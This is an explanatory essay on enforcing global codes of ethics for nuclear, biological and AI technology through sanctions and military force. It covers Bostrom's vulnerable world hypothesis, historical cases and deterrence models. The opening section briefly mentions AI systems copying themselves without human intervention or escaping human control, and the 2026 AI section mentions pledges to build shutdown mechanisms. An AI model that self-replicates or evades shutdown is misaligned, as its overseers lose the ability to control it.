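# Enforcing Global Codes of Ethics on Dangerous Technology by Sanctions and Military Force: Deterrence and Unintended Costs

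## What is a global code of ethics backed by sanctions and force?

A global code of ethics for a dangerous technology sets out what no one anywhere may do with it. The usual candidates are nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because a single state or group could use any of them to cause harm far beyond its own borders. Most codes of ethics rely on conscience, reputation and professional discipline. Under a stronger version, governments would also enforce the code by punishing violators with economic penalties and, as a last resort, using military force to stop them.

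The rules against the spread of nuclear weapons are an established example of a global code backed by sanctions and force. The political scientist Reid Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion* (2025), counts at least 21 occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to uphold them. AI has no comparable rules. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a study of AI governance, finds no consensus among states and even less willingness to coordinate. It identifies the lack of red lines as the main gap, above all for AI that humans could not control or contain. Some experts want to fill that gap through the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on clear, verifiable limits, as eWeek reported in *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. The limits would cover uses of AI, such as deploying lethal weapons, and the behaviour of AI systems, such as copying themselves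 without human intervention.

### Codes, declarations, treaties and norms

Codes of ethics differ in whom they bind and how strictly. A professional code sets out duties for the members of an occupation. The doctors' Hippocratic Oath is the familiar model, and the Institute for Social Invention, a London group, has proposed a version for scientists, engineers and executives, which The Christian Science Monitor printed in *'Do no harm,' scientists are told*. Such an oath binds an engineer who takes it, but not the ministry that employs the engineer or colleagues who decline to take it.

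In a political declaration, governments state publicly what they intend or think right without taking on a legal duty, whereas a treaty creates one. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a document titled "code of conduct" may be a treaty. *The Law of Treaties* explains that this depends on whether the parties expressed a will to be bound. Even a solemn declaration with a hundred signatures may therefore not be binding.

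A norm is a collective expectation about the proper behaviour of actors with a given identity, according to the standard definition given by the Carnegie Endowment (2017). It complains that officials and journalists often use the word for policy instruments that are not norms. The difference between a norm and a document matters in practice because governments can sign a treaty that no one expects them to keep. They can also shun a weapon because using it would disgrace them, even if no treaty forbids it.

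In *How can international security keep up with technology?* (World Economic Forum, 2015), Anja Kaspersen and Andrew Hagan called for worldwide agreement on ethical codes for emerging technologies. They conceded that not everyone would abide by the codes, but saw them as a foundation for further measures. The argument over enforcement is about what those measures should be.

### Economic and military backing

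Economic sanctions restrict trade, finance, assets or travel to change or punish a target's conduct. Military force, which ranges from naval blockades to air strikes and invasion, faces a legal obstacle that sanctions mostly avoid, because the United Nations Charter tells member states to refrain from the threat or use of force. The Charter leaves room for measures that the Security Council endorses and for self-defence, as Carayannis and Draper note in an article on AI and war. A government that attacks a weapons laboratory without the Council's approval will usually plead self-defence, so it matters how imminent the danger is. Pre-emptive force responds to an imminent attack, while preventive force responds to a distant or merely possible threat, such as a laboratory that is years away from producing a weapon.

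Governments hope they will seldom have to carry out such threats. Deterrence discourages an act either by threatening to make the actor suffer for it, which is called punishment, or by making it unlikely to succeed, which is called denial. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a study from the RAND Corporation, notes that threats of economic sanctions or diplomatic exclusion can deter as well as military ones. Economic measures can work either way. A threat to freeze a state's foreign reserves if it enriches uranium to weapons grade is punishment, while an embargo on the centrifuge parts it would need is closer to denial.

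Enforcement requires assurance as well as threats. Assurance is the credible promise that those who comply will not be punished, or in Pauly's wording, "If you comply, I will not carry out my threat." A government that expects sanctions whatever it does has no reason to give anything up. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, treat assurance as necessary for both deterrence and compellence, which is the use of threats to make a target change what it is already doing. Both threats and assurances depend on verification, or checking whether the parties do what they agreed to do, because an enforcer that cannot tell compliance from cheating will punish some states that complied and spare some that cheated.

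### Joy's scientists' oath

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early call to combine a code of ethics with verification. In his *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Joy (2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might put the power of mass destruction into many hands. He thought the only realistic response was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His models were the treaties against biological and chemical weapons.

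Joy expected verification to be hard. In 1945, civilian and military nuclear work were fairly well separated, and instruments could detect radioactivity. The newer technologies were commercial from the start, so inspectors would have to enter companies and computer networks "on an unprecedented scale", which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt "a strong code of ethical conduct, resembling the Hippocratic oath", and to blow the whistle on violations even if they faced serious personal consequences. The oath was part of the verification system because scientists could report on places that inspectors could not easily see.

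Joy's closing pages contain a warning about sanctions and do not call for either sanctions or military strikes. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have placed atomic energy under international control. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes's view that Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan, doomed it by insisting on penalties. Rhodes added that Stalin's government would almost certainly have refused anyway, so the episode is weak evidence about penalties, though it does show that they can become an obstacle before a code exists.

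The mathematician John von Neumann doubted as early as 1955 that anyone could carry out such a programme. Matt Clancy, in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), quotes him as writing that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that no one can "separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought that only ending all technological progress would prevent the harmful ones.

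### Bostrom's urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) starts from a similar worry and arrives at much stronger institutions. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

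Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining a different history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. In Bostrom's version, a battery, a metal object and some glass would have been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret, because persuading colleagues to avoid the subject would have meant telling them why. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, the expelled students would have speculated about the reason, and scientists abroad would have discovered the method themselves. No police force could have collected all the world's glass and metal.

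Bostrom's hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is the current world order, which has three features. States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop every individual or small group from committing even the most widely condemned crimes. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary, so that a great many people and governments follow their own interest, while a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation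 even at high cost to themselves.

Catastrophe could strike such a world in several ways. In the "easy nukes" story, one person can destroy a city. Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, which arises when moderate harm becomes extremely easy to cause or extreme harm moderately easy. If one person in a million would use such a device whatever the penalty, a world of eight billion contains 8,000 of them. This danger looks nearest in biology. In a forecasting tournament that Clancy describes, specialists gave about a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. Generalist forecasters with good track records said 4 per cent. The question covered any engineered pathogen, whoever released it, so these figures are only a loose guide to the danger from lone attackers.

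States pose a different danger, the "safe first strike" or Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. During the Cold War, missile submarines let each superpower retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither had much to gain from firing first. Had submarines been easy to find, the side that struck first might have suffered relatively little damage, and fear that the other would strike first could have pushed both towards war. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligence, AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could be a real case. The leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

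Many small harms can also add up. In "worse global warming", the Type-2b vulnerability, no single actor can do much damage, but a vast number each profit from doing a little. Bostrom suspects that a private saving of less than 1 per cent of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's population. The typology also includes bad luck (Type-0), where a technology has a hidden flaw and even cautious, well-coordinated people would have gone ahead with it.

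### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four possible solutions and finds the first two inadequate. Stopping all invention would cause permanent stagnation, itself a catastrophe. Bostrom recommends holding back selected research while speeding up protective technology, but this mostly delays the danger and is no lasting solution where defence is much harder to develop than attack.

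Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives so that half as many were destructive would reduce the risk from a black ball by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many destructive people a given black ball would need before civilisation fell. It might be one, a thousand or a million. Suppose the range spans three to six powers of ten, each about equally likely. Halving the number of destructive people covers only about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is a tenth to a twentieth of that range and fits Bostrom's estimate. A shift towards more peaceable attitudes would do far more good among a handful of nuclear-armed governments.

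That leaves two capacities that the present order lacks. One is preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom's extreme illustration is a device that everyone wears around the neck, which streams sound and video to software and human monitors. Such policing would address lone attackers, but not a government with reasons to strike first. Strong domestic control may even make states more dangerous to each other.

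The other capacity is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons to refuse. For the first-strike danger, it would forbid destructive use of the technology, order the weapons dismantled and send inspectors. For cumulative harms, it would compel free riders to do their share. It would also apply to a state that declined to police its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, and so exposed everyone else to a pandemic that one person could start. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The argument therefore supports enforcing rules against governments, including decent ones. Bostrom concludes that with both capacities in place, most vulnerabilities would be stable and research could safely continue.

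On this view, waiting until the danger is obvious is a poor plan. Decades of obvious nuclear danger led to only limited disarmament, while a published laboratory result could create a new vulnerability within days.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković objects that the urn is a crude model because it treats invention as largely random. He would map the space of possible technologies in advance, so that the black balls can be found and left in the urn. He would also shrink the apocalyptic residual by working against totalitarian movements, which radicalise both followers and victims. His criticism of the metaphor is fair, and a good map would make a code far more precise, but someone would still have to enforce the code to stop others from developing the technologies known to be dangerous.

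Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a pro tanto reason for both surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason in their favour that others may outweigh. He expressly offers no overall verdict. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he considers it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance beyond a short list, which includes the capture of a world government by a pernicious ideology.

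Sanctions and force also fall short of the institutions Bostrom calls for, which would reliably prevent disaster. Penalties make violating a code less attractive, but independent governments still decide whether to comply. Such a code moves the world part of the way out of the semi-anarchic condition, and how far depends on how well the penalties work.

Two claims are in dispute. The first is that the threat of sanctions or attack deters states and groups from dangerous acts they would otherwise commit. The second is that enforcement itself causes harm. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes global control of AI, warns that addressing one existential risk can create another, including war. Penalties aimed at rulers may also harm civilians, and an authority strong enough to enforce one code everywhere might lock in its values for a very long time, leaving no one able to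 revise them.

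## Do codes of ethics restrain dangerous technology without enforcement?

Judging what sanctions or air strikes add requires knowing how much restraint people would have shown without them. Some codes have worked, at least for a while, with no government threatening violators, while others failed almost as soon as governments signed them.

### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium. Colleagues pointed out that bacteria of the same species live in the human gut, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new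 resistance to antibiotics, or splice DNA from animal viruses into them.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They replaced the pause with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment looked, the stronger the laboratory's physical barriers had to be, and for many experiments researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits.

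As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, their leaders knew one another, and anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the result. Waiting delayed their work by only some months, and the researchers themselves were the people most exposed to a leak. Many also feared that legislators would write harsher rules if scientists wrote none.

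The rules did not stay voluntary for long. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and he lost federal funding. Asilomar is good evidence that a profession can agree on rules and hold back for a year or two. The decades of compliance that followed are weaker evidence that such rules work without enforcement, because by then a laboratory could lose its funding for a breach.

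### The nuclear taboo

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them. Any general rule that keeps these states from using nuclear weapons is largely unwritten. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls it the nuclear taboo, "a de facto prohibition against the first use of nuclear weapons". In her account, anti-nuclear campaigners and some governments without the bomb made its use shameful during the first decades of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union also developed a norm of restraint after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

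The rival explanation is that fear of retaliation deterred leaders from using nuclear weapons. Both accounts fit the standoff between the superpowers, when a first strike would have been close to suicide. Restraint is harder to explain by deterrence when the enemy had no nuclear weapons. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, and North Vietnam could not have retaliated in kind. Fear of a Soviet or Chinese response might still explain the restraint, as might a shortage of targets suited to such large weapons.

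Some scholars doubt that the nuclear taboo exists. The textbook *Strategy in the Contemporary World* treats it as unproven because it has never faced a truly hard test, such as a nuclear state letting an invader destroy it without using its arsenal. Joshua Schwartz defines the taboo as an abhorrence so strong that nobody even considers using nuclear weapons. He argued in 2024 that it is a myth because policymakers have seriously considered using them several times. He also cites polls in China, France, Israel, Britain and the United States that found majority or near-majority support for nuclear use in certain circumstances.

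Schwartz's evidence counts heavily against a taboo in his strict sense, but it is consistent with a weaker norm that leaders weigh alongside other considerations and that is sometimes decisive. Even this weaker norm carries a kind of penalty, because a government that broke it could not hide what it had done and could expect other states to treat it as an outcast.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

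Biological weapons are much easier to conceal. States that join the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for hostile purposes. The convention did not provide for inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Baum and Wilson note in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering* (2013) that one of the programme's projects was a highly virulent form of anthrax that resisted antibiotics.

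In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American officials who suspected the truth could not prove it. The outside world learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

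Ken Alibek, once deputy head of the Soviet agency Biopreparat, later recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little need of them. The Soviet government valued its biological weapons more and kept them. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and reassured Moscow about the American one, although inspectors would have struggled to tell a weapons plant from a vaccine plant.

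The Biological Weapons Convention has had some value. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, judges that a strong taboo and broad political agreement appear to be slowing the spread of biological weapons, at least for now, despite the lack of enforcement. Inspectors do not guarantee compliance. Syria's government used chemical weapons even after joining the chemical weapons treaty, which has inspectors.

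### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter human cells. Chinese health guidelines from 2003 forbade using altered embryos to start a pregnancy, but they carried no criminal penalty. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had declared that it would be irresponsible to start such a pregnancy before researchers had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed.

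Many laboratories had the necessary tools, and almost all respected the rule. He Jiankui broke it in secret, with forged ethics papers. Several American scientists knew of his plans or of the pregnancy. Some objected to him in private, but none raised a public alarm. Their public silence is a problem for Joy's scheme, which relied on scientists to blow the whistle.

Punishment came too late to protect the children, who may pass their edited genes on to their own descendants. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen found that He had practised medicine illegally in pursuit of fame and profit, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. China then made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos. These penalties may deter imitators, though their effect is hard to separate from that of the worldwide condemnation.

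### The present codes for AI

Codes of ethics for AI multiplied in the late 2010s. Ben Green's *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021) cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, in which the number rose from two in 2014 to sixteen in 2018. Green found technology ethics "vague and toothless" in practice. He argued that companies could use the language of ethics to fend off regulation without changing their behaviour, which critics call ethics-washing.

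The code with the widest formal backing comes from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Its General Conference adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, when UNESCO had 193 member states. Under the recommendation, governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and people should not hand life-and-death decisions to machines. Member states report on their progress but face no penalty for failing to make any. The United States, which had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, did not take part in the adoption. China took part and has continued to run one of the world's largest surveillance systems.

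A newer code, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), deals specifically with frontier models, the most capable AI systems. It came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November. Developers who signed it promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting models down, even during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories agreed to share warnings of serious incidents.

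The French announcement set no timetable for these promises and no sanctions for signatories that break them, as Libnanews noted in *International security of the AI* (2026). The signatories also did not agree on a common limit to the risks a developer may take, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

Published lists of the signatories differ. Stanciuc counted six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the same countries and companies, plus four civil-society groups. The Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. The call remained open to new signatories,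 which may explain the extra countries. None of these lists includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

The call may achieve little without the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau did not object to the content but expected the call to fail without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before". Some governments had already gone further. Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight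 body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Researchers have also drafted AI treaties that carry penalties.

Google and Meta had already signed a different voluntary code, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should have internal controls under the accord, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord created no new legal requirements, and President Donald Trump called it "morally binding".

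Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, argues that once companies make voluntary pledges publicly, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, could punish those that break them. That would give a code some force against American companies, but none against a foreign government.

### Why some codes hold

Restraint has come most easily where few people had the skill, nobody gained much by breaking the rule, and others would notice a breach. Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion from a wider survey of technology bans. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when a single body makes and enforces the rules. Human cloning fits this pattern, because most countries banned it and hardly anyone wanted it. So do lasers designed to blind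 soldiers, which governments outlawed in 1995 before any army had used them in battle. But weapons developers later built lasers that dazzle people, which may partly evade the ban.

The American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s but failed, largely because computer code is easy to copy. Advanced AI is easier to control in one respect, because developers train the largest models in enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. But anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it, and demand for AI is also far greater than it ever was for cloning.

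Competition makes restraint harder still. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of institutions deciding how far to keep their AI research out of military hands. An institution's payoff is β(1 − r)R + γr − κr², where r is its own restraint, from 0 to 1, and R is the average restraint of its rivals. β is the advantage from military work, γ is the prestige of appearing ethical, and κ is the loss from holding back. The first term means that an institution gains more by not holding back when its rivals show more restraint.

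If all the institutions are alike, each settles at a restraint level of r = γ/(β + 2κ). With the paper's default values of 0.8 for β, 0.3 for γ and 0.6 for κ, restraint is only 0.15. A code that doubled the prestige of good behaviour would raise it to 0.30. Sahoo and colleagues therefore want institutions to have a binding veto over dangerous uses. Their model cannot show that a veto would work, because they chose the values themselves and set restraint under a veto equal to the level the veto requires. The model does explain why sincere people might sign a code and still fail to keep it.

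### Internalised norms or penalties?

One view is that internalized norms restrain people more than any penalty does. Someone who thinks it monstrous to build a plague weapon will refuse even when nobody is watching, whereas someone who only fears punishment will try to avoid getting caught. Recreational drugs seem to support this view. Sandberg observes that they receive perhaps more legal attention than any other type of crime, yet their use remains widespread after decades of enforcement. No enforcement body exists for biological weapons, yet few states are known to have sought them.

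The comparison between drugs and anthrax is weaker than it looks because millions of people want drugs and very few want anthrax. One government that did want anthrax weapons signed the treaty banning them and built them anyway. The same could happen with AI if governments or companies expect the winner of a race to gain lasting military or commercial power.

Norms and penalties also depend on each other. American officials could cut off Cline's funding because biologists had already agreed that such experiments needed approval. Governments seldom bear the cost of sanctions to enforce a rule they do not believe in. But someone may still break a norm that nearly everyone accepts, as He's experiment showed, and with some technologies a single violation could cause a catastrophe.

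## When does a threat of punishment deter?

A government considering a forbidden weapons programme can weigh what it would gain against the punishment it might suffer. Economists have analysed crime this way since the 1960s. The method leaves out pride, anger and misjudgement, but it shows how likely punishment must be for a threat to deter.

### The basic calculation

Let B be the gain from the programme, C the penalty, and r the chance that enforcers catch the violator and punish it. All three are the violator's estimates, so r is low if an enforcer looks hesitant, even if it fully intends to act. Assume for now that a government that complies neither gains nor loses.

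Some penalties do not end the violator's programme. Trade sanctions, for example, may impoverish a country that keeps its bomb. The violator then keeps its gain, B, and suffers a penalty, C, with probability r, so its expected payoff is B − rC. The threat deters only if this payoff is negative, which requires r to be greater than B/C. If the gain is 100 and the penalty is 300, in the same units, the probability of punishment must be above one third.

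An air strike that wrecks the laboratory also takes away the gain, so the violator enjoys the gain only if it escapes. The violator can therefore expect (1 − r)B − rC, which is negative when r exceeds B/(B + C), or 25 per cent with the same numbers. If r is 30 per cent, a violator that would keep its programme expects 100 − 90 = 10 and goes ahead, while one that would lose it expects 70 − 90 = −20 and holds back.

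A government may value a weapon far more if it thinks it needs the weapon to survive. If the gain is 3,000 and the penalty is still 300, the threat of punishment alone can't deter, because even a certain penalty is only a tenth of the gain. Enforcement that destroys the programme can still deter, but it must succeed about 91 per cent of the time (3,000/3,300). Nearly all the deterrence then comes from denying the government the weapon, since the penalty lowers the required success rate only from 100 per cent to 91.

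The calculation treats a 30 per cent chance of losing 300 as equivalent to a certain loss of 90. A cautious leader may fear the gamble more than the certain loss, and a desperate one may fear it less. If sanctions hurt the population but spare the ruler who makes the decision, C should include only the harm that reaches the ruler.

### Why compliance must be safe

If enforcers have a 10 per cent chance of punishing a compliant state, by mistake or because of some other grievance, that state can expect to lose 30. The state that complied because it expected to lose 20 by violating now does better to violate, even though the threat against violators has not changed. If q is the chance of undeserved punishment, r must now exceed (B + qC)/(B + C) to deter violation, or 32.5 per cent in this example. If q is as high as r, no penalty deters, because a compliant state faces the same risk of punishment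 without the gain from violating.

Making a threat more credible can also make it harder for the target to believe that complying will prevent an attack. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to *The Art of Coercion*. Bombers near the border, for example, are evidence that the enforcer is ready to attack whether or not the target complies. Pauly counted threats and assurances in the American government's National Security Strategy documents since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

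Cebul and colleagues argue that the credibility of an enforcer's assurances depends on its power and its reputation for restraint. A very powerful state can punish easily, which makes its threats believable but also gives a target less reason to trust its assurances.

Pauly's *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* explains that even a sincere enforcer may end up punishing a state that gave way. If one penalty backs several demands, a concession on weapons may bring no relief while another dispute continues. An ally or a hostile legislature may want more than the enforcer does and impose its own penalties. A target that admits to a secret laboratory may also provide evidence for new accusations. Pauly recommends attaching a separate penalty to each demand and restraining allies that want more. The enforcer can also reveal what it already knows to the target, so that a confession gives less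 away.

Criminals face the same problem when victims doubt that paying will help. In May 2017 the WannaCry virus locked files on about 230,000 computers, and the hackers demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. A week later only about 300 victims had paid. Victims could see that their files were locked, but they had little reason to think that paying would unlock them. Some presumably had backups, so distrust may not explain the whole shortfall.

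In 1941 the United States imposed an oil embargo on Japan, which depended on it for about 80 per cent of its oil. When Japanese diplomats offered concessions in late August and early September, President Roosevelt added conditions, and on 26 November he made ten more demands. In Pauly's account, Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and they chose war. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain that choice by a fanatical and militaristic government. Japan's army was also unwilling to leave China, so a more reassuring American policy might still have failed.

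Penalties also stop deterring once a violator has nothing more to lose. Pauly notes that if robbers faced the death penalty, more of them might murder their victims. Similarly, a state already under the heaviest possible sanctions for enriching uranium would risk little additional punishment by building a bomb.

### Will the enforcer carry out the threat?

The chance r equals the chance that someone detects the violation multiplied by the chance that someone then punishes it. If detection is 60 per cent likely and punishment follows detection half the time, r is 30 per cent. Perfect detection would raise r only to 50 per cent.

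The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, suffered from both weaknesses. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20 per cent larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to those that officials knew of or suspected, according to the sources cited by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*

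Punishment also harms the enforcer, which may lose trade or soldiers or face retaliation. Once a violation has happened, the enforcer may therefore prefer to resume business. A potential violator that foresees this will ignore the threat. Threats of massive force are especially hard to believe when the offence is small. The Global Stability Network, a research group that favours economic deterrence, argues that economic threats are more believable because governments can begin with limited measures and add to them. It concedes that targets may evade these measures through other trading partners.

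Pauly cites estimates that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time. These figures probably understate how often deterrence works, because a threat that succeeds before anyone tests it may leave no crisis for historians to count. Even so, they suggest that the threatening country's strength alone is a poor guide to whether a target will give way.

Governments can make a threat more credible by making punishment hard to call off. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the trade treaty of 1947, a government accused of breaking the rules could veto both the ruling and any retaliation, and members used sanctions only once. When the World Trade Organization took over in 1995, it let retaliation go ahead unless every member agreed to stop it. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the new organisation's more demanding rules without this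 change.

In December 2019 the World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped functioning because the United States had blocked new appointments, and a government that lost a case could again delay penalties by appealing. Automatic penalties also need to end as dependably as they begin, or governments will be less sure that complying will bring relief.

### Who punishes the non-punishers?

Suppose that stopping a dangerous programme is worth 5 to each of 20 countries, and that sanctions cost 20 to whichever country imposes them. Together the countries would gain 100, but a country acting alone would lose more than it gained, so each waits for another to act, which is called free-riding. A country with a larger stake, say 30, would act even if nobody helped. A few powerful states therefore tend to do the enforcing, and they are likely to enforce the rules that matter most to them.

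The political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled the problem in "An Evolutionary Approach to Norms" (1986). Twenty simulated players have repeated chances to cheat. A player who cheats gains 3 points, and every other player loses 1. Each of the others has some chance of seeing the cheating. That chance varies from one opportunity to the next, and the player knows it before deciding whether to cheat. A witness can punish the cheat, in which case the cheat loses 9 points and the witness loses 2.

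Each player's boldness determines how much risk of exposure it accepts, and its vengefulness determines how often it punishes. After four rounds, the highest scorers leave two copies of themselves in the next generation and the lowest scorers leave none. Small random mutations keep some variety in the population.

Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations and got mixed results, but he concluded that the norm against cheating would usually collapse. Vengeful players lost points by punishing cheats while everyone shared the benefit, so lenient players tended to outscore them. Once few players punished cheats, players could gain by cheating. Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. A player who saw a witness fail to punish a cheat could take 9 points from that witness, again losing 2 points. In all five runs of the new game, cheating became rare.

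Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, reran both games 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which computers could not have done in 1986. The norm almost always collapsed without the metanorm, as Axelrod had concluded. With the metanorm, it was nearly always in place after 100 generations but had usually collapsed in the long run. It collapsed because cheating was rare. Timid players cheat only when they are unlikely to be seen, and a witness who fails to punish them is then also unlikely to be seen. Lenience therefore becomes safe, so players grow more lenient and then bolder about cheating.

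The result also depends on the size of the penalties. In Axelrod's version, a player can gain at most 3 points a round by cheating but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the points lost by both non-punishers and the players who punish them to a tenth, the norm soon collapsed. When they raised the reward for cheating from 3 points to 10, the norm survived in almost every run, because more frequent cheating gave players more chances to catch anyone who failed to punish it.

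A later replication, *The evolution of metanorms* (2009), broadly supported Axelrod but found that metanorms fail between groups of unequal power unless the model includes a more elaborate system of sanctions. That matters for world politics, where power is very unequal. Governments also negotiate and plan ahead, which these simulated players cannot do. The models show that pressure on bystanders can sustain a norm, good or bad, under some conditions, but not how often those conditions hold among states.

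The nearest real equivalent is the secondary sanction, a penalty on foreign companies that do business with a sanctioned country. The United States can impose such penalties because so many companies need its banks and its market. Secondary sanctions spread the work of enforcement, but they do not make the United States answerable to other countries, because smaller countries cannot impose the same penalties on American companies.

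### Actors whom no penalty deters

The deterrence calculation assumes that a violator minds the penalty. The would-be destroyers in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" do not mind it enough to be deterred. They might act out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, or curiosity about what would happen. Bostrom argues that human character varies so much that some fraction of people will choose almost any given act, however self-defeating. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

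For an attacker who expects to die and does not care, C is effectively zero, and the threshold B/(B + C) rises to 100 per cent. Such a person will try if there is any chance of success. Police may still stop attempts, but they have to stop almost all of them. If there were 8,000 attackers, as in the "easy nukes" story, police who intercepted 99 per cent of them would miss 80.

Threats can still influence the people around such an attacker. A supplier wants to stay in business, and a government that shelters terrorists has territory and revenue to lose. Threats can also deter some attackers, such as an extortionist who wants to live to spend the money.

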